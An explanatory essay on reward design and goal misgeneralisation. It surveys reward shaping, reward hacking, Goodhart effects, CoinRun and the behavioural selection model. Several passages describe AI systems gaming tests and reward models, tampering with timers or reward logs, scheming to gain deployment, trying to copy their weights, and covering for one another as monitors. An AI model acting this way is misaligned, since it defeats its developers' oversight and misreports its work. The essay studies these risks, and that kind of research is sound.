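Abel and Ho compare rewards to a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and a reward function's meaning lies in which policies it ranks above others. Two reward functions can therefore mean the same thing, just as two sentences can. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a more useful way to change the rewards without changing the task. Researchers call the addition of small rewards for progress *reward shaping*. To do it safely, designers can choose any function Φ (phi) that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Whenever the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, they add

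$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a long run, almost all of these additions cancel out:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+\gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+\dots=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Only the starting state's potential is left. Since it is the same for every policy, the additions don't affect which policy is best.

Suppose one cup is left on the floor, γ is 0.9, and the robot needs three steps to grip the cup, turn and drop it in the bin. The designers could add a flat bonus of 0.45 for gripping a cup, or they could set the potential to 0.5 while the robot holds a cup and 0 otherwise. With the potential, gripping still adds 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, but letting go subtracts 0.5.

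| Policy | Original return | With the flat bonus | With the potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put the cup in the bin | 0.81 | 1.26 | 0.81 |
| Grip and release the cup forever | 0 | 2.37 | 0 |

With the flat bonus, the best policy is to play with the cup. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm reported a similar problem with an agent learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward repeatedly. Ng and colleagues proved that, unless the designers know more about the environment, any change to the rewards risks changing the best policy, except rescaling them all or adding a term that comes from a potential.

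Two reward functions that specify the same task can train a robot differently. If the potential is added to the reward, the robot gets some reward for gripping a cup before it first finds the bin, so training can strengthen gripping much earlier. If reward shapes motives by strengthening whatever led to it, as Turner argues, robots trained with the two functions might end up with different motives.

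### The boat that went in circles

Designers often reward a *proxy*, something that is easy to measure and usually goes along with what they want. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent that played a boat-racing game. Its developers wanted it to race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the way. The agent found a place where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, collecting points instead of following the track. This is specification gaming, since the agent didn't interfere with the score.

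Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of when this can happen. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks in the wrong order:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi)<J_{\text{true}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

Here J is a policy's expected return. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen:

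| True rewards for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy rewards | Hackable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: it prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: it prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

Designers can safely leave out a detail only if it could never outweigh the ones they keep. Even the safe proxies in this table stop being safe if the robot can act at random. In the first row, for example, one policy could clean the attic half the time and do nothing else, while another could clean the attic 40% of the time and always clean the kitchen. The proxy ranks the first policy higher (0.5 to 0.4), although the second has the higher true value (1.4 to 0.5).

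Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose any probability for each action, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rank all policies equally. This holds even if the agent is restricted to policies that score very well on the proxy. If there are only finitely many policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in the finite result, which fails if the policies differ only along a single line, for instance in how often they clean one room. It similarly proves that a planner with a perfect reward function but an imperfect model of the world will rank some policies in the wrong order if it can choose from a large enough range.

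These results are less alarming than they sound, because a proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, and the agent may never encounter that pair. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward function leaves out the climate. But they also conclude that designers can't make a reward function safe just by choosing a narrow task, because the function will always leave out something else the designers care about.

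*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. They start with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and call it hackable only if the policy that does best on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This seems closer to developers' worry that training will make a system worse than the one they started with.

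### When more training makes things worse

*Goodhart's law* is the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Exam results may reflect what students know until they have strong enough reasons to cheat. In reinforcement learning, the law predicts that training on a proxy will improve the true result at first and then make it worse.

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how optimising a proxy reward affects the true return in small simulated worlds. They generated true rewards at random, along with proxies that differed from them to varying degrees, and trained policies on each proxy with increasing optimisation pressure. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true return rose and then fell as the pressure increased. This percentage depends on how they chose the worlds and rewards, so it doesn't measure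 how often the problem occurs in real systems.

They explain the effect geometrically. Suppose the trash robot can work up to an hour a day and starts out idle. It can clean a corner that its camera sees or a corridor that it doesn't. An hour in the corner earns 2 points and an hour in the corridor earns 1, but the true values are reversed. Training first increases both activities, the corner twice as fast as the corridor, until the robot spends 40 minutes in the corner and 20 in the corridor. Its true score has risen from 0 to 1.33. The hour is now full, so the robot can earn more points only by taking time from the corridor. If training continues until the robot spends the whole hour in the corner, its points rise from 1.67 to 2 while its true score falls to 1.

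Karwowski and colleagues also propose a way to stop training before the true return can fall. The designers have to estimate how far the proxy might be from the true reward, and if they are cautious they may give up some real improvement.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study very capable agents with a fixed reward function that scores outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. A humanoid robot with an untrained network would fall over harmlessly, but a superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary reward function might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, designers would need to supply an impractically large amount of information to make such a reward function safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe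 and still gives valuable results.

They acknowledge that most known cases of specification gaming have been harmless and that designers can usually fix them by changing the objective. Their argument, like Cohen's, applies only to an agent that maximises its reward.

### Rewarding the means

A reward function can also fail by rewarding a step towards the goal as if it were the goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe an environment with three states. An agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state, worth 0. To reach the goal, which is worth a lot, it has to pass through an unpleasant state worth −1. After reaching the goal, it returns to the ordinary state and waits a long time for another chance.

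An agent can work, queue at an airport or be on holiday, and these earn 0, −1 and 20 per step. Each holiday takes 100 steps of work, one step of queueing and one step of holiday, so the average reward is (20 − 1)/102, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the designer changes the reward for queueing to +1, because queueing leads to holidays. Taking holidays now earns an average of 21/102, or about 0.21, but staying in the queue forever earns 1. An agent that maximises this new reward will never leave the queue, and its average under the original rewards is −1, the worst possible.

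Marklund and colleagues prove that in an environment like this, even a slight confusion of means and ends can lead to the worst policy if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. This only happens if the agent can stay in the intermediate state. If airport staff always moved the queue along, the mistaken reward would do little harm. The designers could also have encouraged queueing safely by giving the queue a potential, since the agent would then earn nothing extra by staying there.

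### Learning the reward from people

Designers don't have to write the reward function themselves, since a network can learn it from people's choices. This is useful when people can recognise good work but can't define it. Designers still have to decide who judges the work, what the judges see, and how to interpret their choices.

A judge who sees too little can reward the wrong behaviour. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera. The learned reward wrongly scored this as a success.

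Choices are hard to interpret because people can make the same choice for different reasons. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Marklund and colleagues note that an assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. A common method for learning rewards from choices assumes that people compare only the rewards in the clips they see. But people also think about what will happen next, so they may prefer a clip of a traveller joining the queue to one of the traveller staying at work. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps this way, the method learns how much future reward each state leads to and treats that as the reward. In their three-state environment, this can produce an agent that never leaves the queue.

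Better learned rewards seem to help. Karwowski and colleagues cite work by Gao and others, who trained language models against learned rewards and found that quality rose and then fell. The fall was less sharp with larger reward models and more data. Skalse and colleagues think learned rewards are almost certainly hackable by their strict definition. They recommend using these rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deploying it.

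### Having a language model write the reward

Language models can also write reward functions as computer code. Eureka, a system from 2023, asks a model for several candidate reward functions, trains a policy on each, and has the model revise the best one using numerical results. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a simulated humanoid was told to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. Trained with Eureka's reward function, the humanoid threw the package, but the numerical results looked fine because the package reached the target.

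In Lee and colleagues' own system, the model GPT-5 breaks the instruction into smaller tasks and writes reward code for them. After training, GPT-5 watches videos of the results, identifies which parts went wrong and revises the code, for five rounds in all. The robot trained this way pushed the package as instructed. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, both systems did much better than reward functions written by people.

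People still wrote the instructions, or took them from the benchmark, and chose how to score the results. Lee and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1, judge whether the robots followed their instructions. This is reasonable for a task like pushing a package, but it would be less reliable for one where the judge could make the same mistake as the model that wrote the reward.

In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to build reward functions from a growing collection of reusable parts. In 17 simulated tasks, their method beat earlier ones by 25.2% on locomotion and 6.6% on manipulation. The method turns a measure of success into useful rewards, but people still have to choose that measure, just as they choose the fitness function in Singh, Lewis and Barto's search for rewards.

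Liu and colleagues write that the choice of reward function "entirely determines the behavior that is learned". That is too strong, because a system can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. The assumption is also risky, because designers who trust the reward might stop checking what their system has learned.

### Rewards from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human ratings limit what AI can discover, because people usually judge an action before seeing its consequences. A person who rates a cake recipe by reading it may miss something that would be obvious after tasting the cake. They propose instead that rewards come from measurable results in the world, such as a user's heart rate and sleep if the goal is fitness, or exam scores if the goal is to learn a language.

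They suggest using a network to combine these measurements into a reward, because any one of them could be a bad proxy. The network would adjust the combination according to the user's feedback. If a fitness assistant pushes someone to exercise through an injury, the user can complain and the network can give more weight to pain. A small amount of feedback could guide a large amount of learning. The designers still have to choose which measurements are available, whose feedback counts and how quickly it changes the reward.

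Steven Byrnes criticises this plan in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). An agent that wants satisfied users could deceive or pressure them into giving good feedback. Users can correct only the problems they notice, and a capable agent might behave well until it could stop them from changing its reward. Silver and Sutton compare their process to the way people adjust each other's goals when something goes wrong, but that adjustment works partly because most people already care somewhat about others.

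Byrnes's prediction depends on what training would make the agent want, and an agent that came to care about its user's health might welcome the corrections. But Silver and Sutton don't explain in their plan how to train such an agent instead of one that wants good feedback. Byrnes thinks researchers should look for reward functions that would give a machine something like human compassion. To find one, they would need to know which motives a reward function produces, as well as which outcomes it scores highly.

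## Why one reward signal is compatible with many goals

An AI system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct, like the imaginary robot that had only ever seen white paper cups. Researchers have produced real cases of this problem, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, nothing else gave any reward, and the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the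 end of the level.

The reward function correctly rewarded only the coin. But during training, running to the right always led to the coin and was apparently easier to learn than pursuing the coin itself.

Even "run to the right" wasn't the only goal that fitted the agents' behaviour in training. The learning algorithm trained an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which predicts future reward. The critic predicted the most reward near the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept running on all 114 occasions, although the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall. The reward was for reaching the coin, but the critic assigned the most value to the area near the wall, and the actor kept moving right. If desires belong to the part of a system that predicts reward, as Pober thinks, this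 agent desired the wall even though it ran past it.

In a second game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. The designers had avoided the mistake that Marklund and colleagues warned against, which is rewarding a means as if it were an end. They rewarded only opening chests, and the agents still learned to pursue keys.

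*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an unplanned case. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and received a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each mistake. During training, a second player that knew the order often accompanied the agent, so the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed, kept receiving negative rewards, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

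This agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to detect its mistake. But it had never needed that information to decide whom to follow, because following the partner had always worked. The network that learned when to switch levers, by contrast, could only work out what to do from its recent rewards. An agent can therefore receive its reward as an input, and learn entirely from reward, without having reward as its goal.

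Shah and colleagues distinguish such cases from plain incompetence. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. An agent that skilfully follows the wrong leader can do much more harm than one that gets stuck.

### How much variety is enough?

The obvious remedy is to vary the coin's position during training. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to go for the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and that randomizing more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues also found that more varied training on CoinRun prevented the problem.

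They also produced the problem just by running an agent for longer than it had been trained to run. In one game, an agent gains 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around, so it learned to favour shields. In a test of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200.

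Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general result about when rare situations fail to rule out a wrong goal. Suppose a mouse should find the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in all but a fraction α of the training levels. The mouse's return in each level lies between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner does perfectly in the ordinary levels and loses at most 1 in each of the others, so

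$$\text{average loss}\le(1-\alpha)\times 0+\alpha\times 1=\alpha$$

Training never finds exactly the best policy. If it can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it might produce the corner-seeking mouse. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is.

In their experiments, ordinary training produced the wrong goal in this maze until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in a version of keys and chests, but only about 1% in a maze where the cheese usually sat on a dish. The figure for CoinRun was 2%. These percentages vary too much for designers to rely on a fixed one.

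Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a way to make rare levels count for more. An agent's *regret* in a level is how far its score falls below the best possible score there. A second program looks for levels with high regret and has the agent practise those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese away from the corner have high regret, so the mouse meets them often until it learns to go for the cheese. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents the agent from learning the wrong goal. In practice, the method worked in the corner maze when only 1% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere.

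Regret-based training failed in the keys-and-chests task when the program had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's highest score so far. The agent rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the program underestimated the agent's regret there. The more flexible of the two methods did worse than ordinary training.

The remedy also works only if somebody can create situations that reveal which goal the system has learned, and can reward the right behaviour in them. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before 2020 to arrange a woman's social life. She always met her friends in restaurants, so the assistant might have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange what she wanted. A designer could have prevented this by including a pandemic in the training data, but only if they had thought of that possibility in advance.

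### Learned objectives and unchosen wants

The agents in these experiments are small networks that react to what is on the screen. A more capable network might learn to plan. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues, introduced the term *mesa-optimisation* for this. A training algorithm searches for a network that scores well, and that network might itself search through possible plans, using its own objective to choose between them. Training selects the network for its results, so that objective only has to produce good results in training.

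As Langosco and colleagues point out, CoinRun doesn't show that an agent is planning toward the wrong objective. An agent can run right without searching through plans, and a network that does search might have the intended objective. But a planner with the wrong objective could be harder to detect. If it understood that its developers would shut it down for behaving badly, it might behave perfectly throughout training. Shah and colleagues note that such a system and a well-meaning one would act identically during training, so even a flawless reward function would give them the same reward.

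Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training a powerful AI will give it wants that nobody chose or could have predicted in detail. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. Someone who knew only that evolution favoured organisms that got enough energy could hardly have predicted that invention.

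In the experiments, as claimed, training produced goals that nobody chose, even in very simple games. It is less clear that nobody could have predicted them.

Brown and Young tried to predict the preferences of their 298 maze agents, some trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze. They used some of each agent's choices between pairs of objects to score every object for that agent. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would pick more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences between objects they had never had to choose between in training.

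The agents also generalised more by shape than by colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in one of their mazes. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. A designer can't assume that one feature always matters more, and may have to test which does for each kind of network and task.

Brown and Young's method of prediction resembles the blocking experiments with rats. An object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its total to a fixed level, and features that are easier to learn get a larger share of the increase. Suppose that level is 4, and shape gains three times as much as colour. An agent trained to find red crosses will value crosses at 3 and red at 1. If its designers then train it on black crosses, the cross is already worth 3, so training adds only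 1, with 0.75 going to the cross and 0.25 to black.

| Feature | After red crosses | After black crosses as well | If trained only on black crosses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross | 3 | 3.75 | 3 |
| Red | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The agent should now prefer a red ring to a black one, even though its latest training rewarded only black objects. The full method also allows for features that agents confuse with one another. It uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted these numbers only to agents with one stage of training, they could still predict the preferences of agents with two stages.

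This is encouraging, but the researchers trained each agent only once, with one kind of network and one algorithm. They also knew in advance that the relevant features were shapes and colours, whereas nobody has a list of the features a language model might come to value.

### From an AI's actions to its influence

For language models, researchers have to reason more abstractly. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) ask which motives would cause their own survival. They start from *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside a network that affect its actions. For example, one pattern might make a robot reach for trash whenever it sees some. A pattern has more influence when the AI's actions depend on it more strongly and in more situations.

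In Mallen and Shlegeris's model, a motive is a pattern that favours whatever actions the AI expects to lead to some result. They use the term to describe behaviour and don't assume that a network has separate parts for its beliefs and its motives.

Their main example is an AI that learns to write code. Its reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. They draw a graph of causes and effects, which in simplified form is a chain:

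**actions → tests passed and reward model's score → reward → influence after deployment → long-term power → whatever the power is for**

The third arrow represents the learning algorithm. The algorithm strengthens patterns whose actions earn more reward, which gives those patterns more influence on the AI that the company deploys. To find out how strongly training favours a motive, we place its aim on the graph and ask whether an AI that competently pursued that aim would also bring about "influence after deployment".

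Suppose a task has ten tests, one of which contains a mistake and accepts only a wrong answer. The reward model adds up to 5 points. A correct program with an honest description passes nine tests and gets 4 points from the reward model, for a total of 13. A program that gives the wrong answer just for the faulty test, with a flattering description, gets 10 + 5 = 15. Three quite different kinds of motive lead to 15:

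- A reward-seeker works out what the tests and the reward model will accept, and supplies it.
- A *schemer* wants something further along the chain, such as a world full of paperclips decades from now. It needs influence after deployment to get this, and it needs reward to get influence, so during training it does what the reward-seeker does.
- A mixture of narrow motives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a *kludge*, might combine an urge to pass every test with an urge to please the reward model. No part of it has to represent reward, and some parts may be simple rules about how to write code.

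An AI that wants to write correct code and describe it honestly earns a reward of only 13. Training therefore weakens the motive its developers intended, relative to the others, whenever the reward has a flaw the AI can exploit. If the developers corrected the faulty test and the reward model stopped rewarding flattery, the intended motive would also earn the highest possible score. They could instead leave the reward alone and change the instructions so that passing a faulty test no longer counts as disobedience.

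Training strengthens some motives only because the AI lacks a better way to satisfy them. Suppose an AI wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can edit the file, it does so, but the learning algorithm still receives the same reward as before, so training doesn't strengthen the motive. If it can't edit the file, it can get a high number only by scoring well, and training strengthens the motive.

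Mallen and Shlegeris give an argument against kludges of narrow motives. When an AI meets a new kind of task, it may have no narrow motive that fits but still know what would score well, so training strengthens a general motive such as reward-seeking. This argument is weaker if developers use only a few kinds of reward, because one motive for passing tests and another for pleasing the reward model might then cover nearly every task.

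The three kinds of motive can produce the same behavior in training and very different behavior later. Developers can tell them apart with an *honest test*, in which they truthfully offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless.

| Motive | Training reward in the example | In an honest test | After deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, honest code | 13 | Should decline | Does what its developers intended |
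| Reward | 15 | Takes the reward | Probably still does what would score well |
| Long-term goal | 15 | Declines, so as to be deployed | Seeks lasting power |
| Kludge | 15 | Depends on the mixture | Depends on the mixture |

The schemer is the most worrying, since power helps with almost any long-term goal. But it may be less successful in training than the table suggests, because it has reason to take risks, such as trying to copy its weights to another computer, and may mistake a trap set by its developers for a real opportunity.

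### What the AI is inclined to want before training

If several motives earn the same reward, something else must determine which one a network ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian inference, in which a conclusion depends on both the evidence and how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. Selection by reward corresponds to the evidence, and the prior covers everything else that makes a network more likely to have one motive than another.

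A single general goal may be simpler for a network to represent than dozens of narrow ones, which favours reward-seekers and schemers. But narrow motives need less reasoning, which favours kludges. There are far more possible long-term goals than goals that amount to wanting reward, which some researchers treat as evidence for schemers. One commenter objected that we can't conclude anything from such counting without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. This objection seems right, and it is much like the problem Thorstad raised with Dreamland.

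The intended motive may have an advantage because pretraining text describes many helpful people, and developers add descriptions of the character they want. Mallen and Shlegeris note that current models often finish training without learning tricks that would have earned more reward, because the models never tried them. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore expect a motive that earns slightly less than the maximum reward to survive quite often.

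Geodesic found that when two options are equally rewarded, the more common one extends its lead. The same applies to motives. Suppose a real wish to do the task controls the model 20% of the time at the start, and a misaligned motive that produces identical behavior in training controls it 10% of the time. The model always succeeds under either motive and fails the other 70% of the time. By the time training has cut failures to 1%, the good motive controls the model about 92% of the time and the misaligned one about 7%.

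If the starting shares were reversed, the bad motive would have the 92%. The two runs would show the same success rate at every step of training, so developers who looked only at performance couldn't tell which run they had. They would find out when the model met a situation where the motives led to different actions.

### Motives that resemble a desire for reward

Other aims besides reward closely match what training selects for. *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines a *fitness-seeker* as any AI that wants, for its own sake, either influence after deployment or something that leads fairly directly to it.

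One type of system aims for a high reward over the whole episode, while another aims only for a high return following its current action. If the only reward comes at the end of an episode and there is no discounting, every action has the same return, so the two types behave alike. They behave differently when actions in the same episode earn different returns. The second type might be safer, because one action is rarely enough to seize power, and the system has no reason to accept a lower return on its current action to improve the return on later ones.

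A third type wants to be deployed and will give up reward for it. It would decline the offer in an honest test, since accepting might lead its developers to retrain it. If a company finds that its models accept such offers and trains them until they stop, it may have removed the desire for reward, or produced a model that wants to be deployed and is harder to catch. For this reason, Redwood Research recommends keeping some good tests out of training. But a company racing its competitors will be tempted to train on every warning sign it has.

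There is some reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer pursues reward because it serves a further goal, so it has to be ready to stop if a better route to that goal appears. If none appears in training, training does nothing to preserve this extra reasoning, and it may fade until only the pursuit of reward is left. Something similar happened to the key-collecting agents, though they were much too simple to scheme. They apparently kept pursuing keys when this no longer led to chests.

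The difference matters if a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another. Two schemers with the same long-term goal have a reason to cover for each other. A monitor that wants only its own reward will usually report the other copy if it expects a reward for doing so.

Mallen has since emphasised how much the behavioural selection model leaves out. An AI might think about its motives and revise them, and Mallen now says this could be the main cause of what AIs want. AIs that share memories or messages might also pass motives on to each other after deployment, much as people get motives from their culture as well as from natural selection. The original model also ignores the order of training. If developers penalise a trick that an AI tries early on, the AI may never try a subtler version that would have worked. In Brown and Young's mazes, though, a version of their method that ignored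 order predicted almost as well.

### When does thinking about reward take over?

The behavioural selection model doesn't say how much training it takes for reward-seeking to spread. *Physics of RL* puts this into equations. On each attempt at a task, a model either reasons about what will earn reward, with probability *p*, or just does the task. Let *a* be its average score when it reasons about reward and *b* its average score when it doesn't. Its expected reward is

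$$J=p\,a+(1-p)\,b$$

Training can raise J by changing any of the three probabilities. The equations use the log-odds of each, which for *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Log-odds can take any value, while the probability stays between 0 and 1. A small change in the log-odds changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times that amount.

Suppose reasoning about reward is rare but useful, with *p* = 0.01, *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4. The gradients on the log-odds of *p* and *b* are then

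$$p(1-p)(a-b)=0.0099\times0.2\approx0.002$$

$$(1-p)\,b(1-b)=0.99\times0.24\approx0.24$$

So training improves the ordinary skill about 120 times as fast as it spreads the habit of reasoning about reward. The model soon does equally well without thinking about reward. After that the habit no longer helps, so a slight advantage on a single task isn't enough to establish it.

Now suppose the model trains on 100 such tasks at once. Each needs its own ordinary skill, but the habit of working out what will earn reward transfers completely between tasks. The 100 small gradients on the habit add up to about 0.2, close to the 0.24 for each ordinary skill. Even so, the ordinary skills catch up while the habit is still rare, and *p* peaks at about 1.5%.

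The result changes if *skill* at reasoning about reward also carries over. The gradient on the log-odds of *a* is *p* × *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.0024 per task and 0.24 in total. Both ways of working then improve equally fast, so reasoning about reward keeps its advantage and continues to spread.

| Training | Gradient on the habit | Gradient on skill with reward reasoning | Gradient on ordinary skill | What happens to the habit |
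| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One task | 0.002 | 0.0024 | 0.24 | Stays near 1% |
| 100 tasks, habit carries over | 0.2 | 0.0024 | 0.24 | Peaks at about 1.5% |
| 100 tasks, habit and skill carry over | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | Takes over |

If the habit were a tenth as common at the start, each of its gradients would be about a tenth as large, and it would take about ten times as many tasks to have the same effect. *Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern in simulations with varied tasks. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more tasks are needed, and the relationship is nearly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

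These results depend on strong assumptions. They assume that every attempt counts as either reasoning about reward or not, and that reasoning about reward has an advantage at the start. They also assume that what the model learns without reasoning about reward doesn't help when it does, and that benefits from different tasks add up. Ordinary skills carry over poorly between tasks in the example, but one commenter pointed out that arithmetic is useful in many tasks and has nothing to do with reward. If ordinary skills carried over as well as reasoning about reward does, the 100 tasks would speed up the learning of both equally, and reasoning about reward would stay rare.

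*Physics of RL* proposes testing the assumptions on language models whose habits and skills experimenters have set in advance. Researchers have already seen reasoning about reward become more common while OpenAI trained its model o3, but that alone doesn't show that variety caused the increase.

If the equations are roughly right, developers face a tradeoff when they vary training. Varied training is the best-supported remedy for goals like running to the right, because the agent eventually meets a level where that goal earns nothing. But it can't expose a desire for reward this way, because an agent that wants reward and knows how to get it will never meet a training level where wanting reward is a disadvantage. Turner replies that varied training selects just as strongly for an agent that wants to do the tasks. This holds only if the reward is correct on every task, which becomes harder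 to ensure as developers add tasks.

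## Experiments on whether language models seek reward

When a grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that wants the grader's approval acts the same as one that wants what the developers intend, so a model's good work can't show which it wants. Cheating is better evidence, but a model can earn a high reward by cheating without wanting reward.

### Why cheating doesn't settle it

By 2025 language models were cheating on tests often enough that people kept asking Alex Turner whether this refuted his 2022 essay. He replied in December 2025 that it didn't, and blamed the confusion on the term "reward hacking", which researchers had defined in 2016 so broadly that it covered two different things. One is what he calls reward optimisation, in which a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting its reward function to always return the largest possible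 number. The other is specification gaming, such as storing the expected answers to a set of tests instead of writing a program that computes them. Turner thinks specification gaming accounts for almost everything people have observed. He admits that the term nearly misled him too. He had drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions were wrong, then remembered that those predictions weren't about specification gaming.

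The distinction seems sound. A model may store the answers only out of a habit that earlier training strengthened, without knowing that a learning algorithm exists. Redwood Research similarly doesn't count an AI with a rote trick of this kind as a fitness-seeker, because the danger is substantially different.

Models sometimes write that they want a high reward, but Turner points out at least four ways to read this. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may be imitating texts in which AIs talk about reward. It may want reward because reward helps it achieve something else. Or it may want reward for its own sake. Only the last reading would count against his 2022 argument.

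Some commenters thought the distinction mattered less than Turner did. One agreed that OpenAI's o3 probably wouldn't short-circuit its reward if it could, but said that models like o3 seem motivated to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people meant, which can include interfering with the tests. Another asked why anyone should care, since a deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite. Someone replied that developers who expect a true reward optimiser should worry less about unintended goals and more about securing the reward process, and that future models may go on learning from reward after deployment.

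It can also be hard to distinguish tampering with a reward function from manipulating its inputs. One commenter described an AI that was supposed to make a computation faster and instead changed the timer so that it read zero. That looks like tampering, but another commenter regarded the timer as an input to the reward function, like the trash robot's camera, which would make changing it equivalent to dangling a cup in front of the lens.

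### Turner's forecasts

The premise about timing that Turner withdrew isn't his only reason for taking reward optimisation more seriously than he did in 2022. He suspects that models may absorb the stereotype of the clever AI that chases reward, and then live up to it. He also thinks developers could easily make a language model put reward first, perhaps just by telling it to. But he still doesn't expect such a model to arise spontaneously, and he has set out what would prove him wrong. A published study would have to show a system that

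- chooses more reward without the task over the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks;
- learned this through standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that taught it to maximise reward;
- tries to influence the reward signal itself, and doesn't merely find unintended ways to complete tasks.

A second forecast, about where such behaviour would come from, requires all of the above plus evidence that the model wasn't just acting out what it had read about AI. Replicating the behaviour in a model that had never seen text about AI would be enough evidence of that.

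These demanding conditions make sense as a test of Turner's claim, but a model could be dangerous without meeting them. For example, it could work out what its grader will accept and produce that, regardless of what its user wants, without tampering with the reward signal.

### A chance to rewrite the reward

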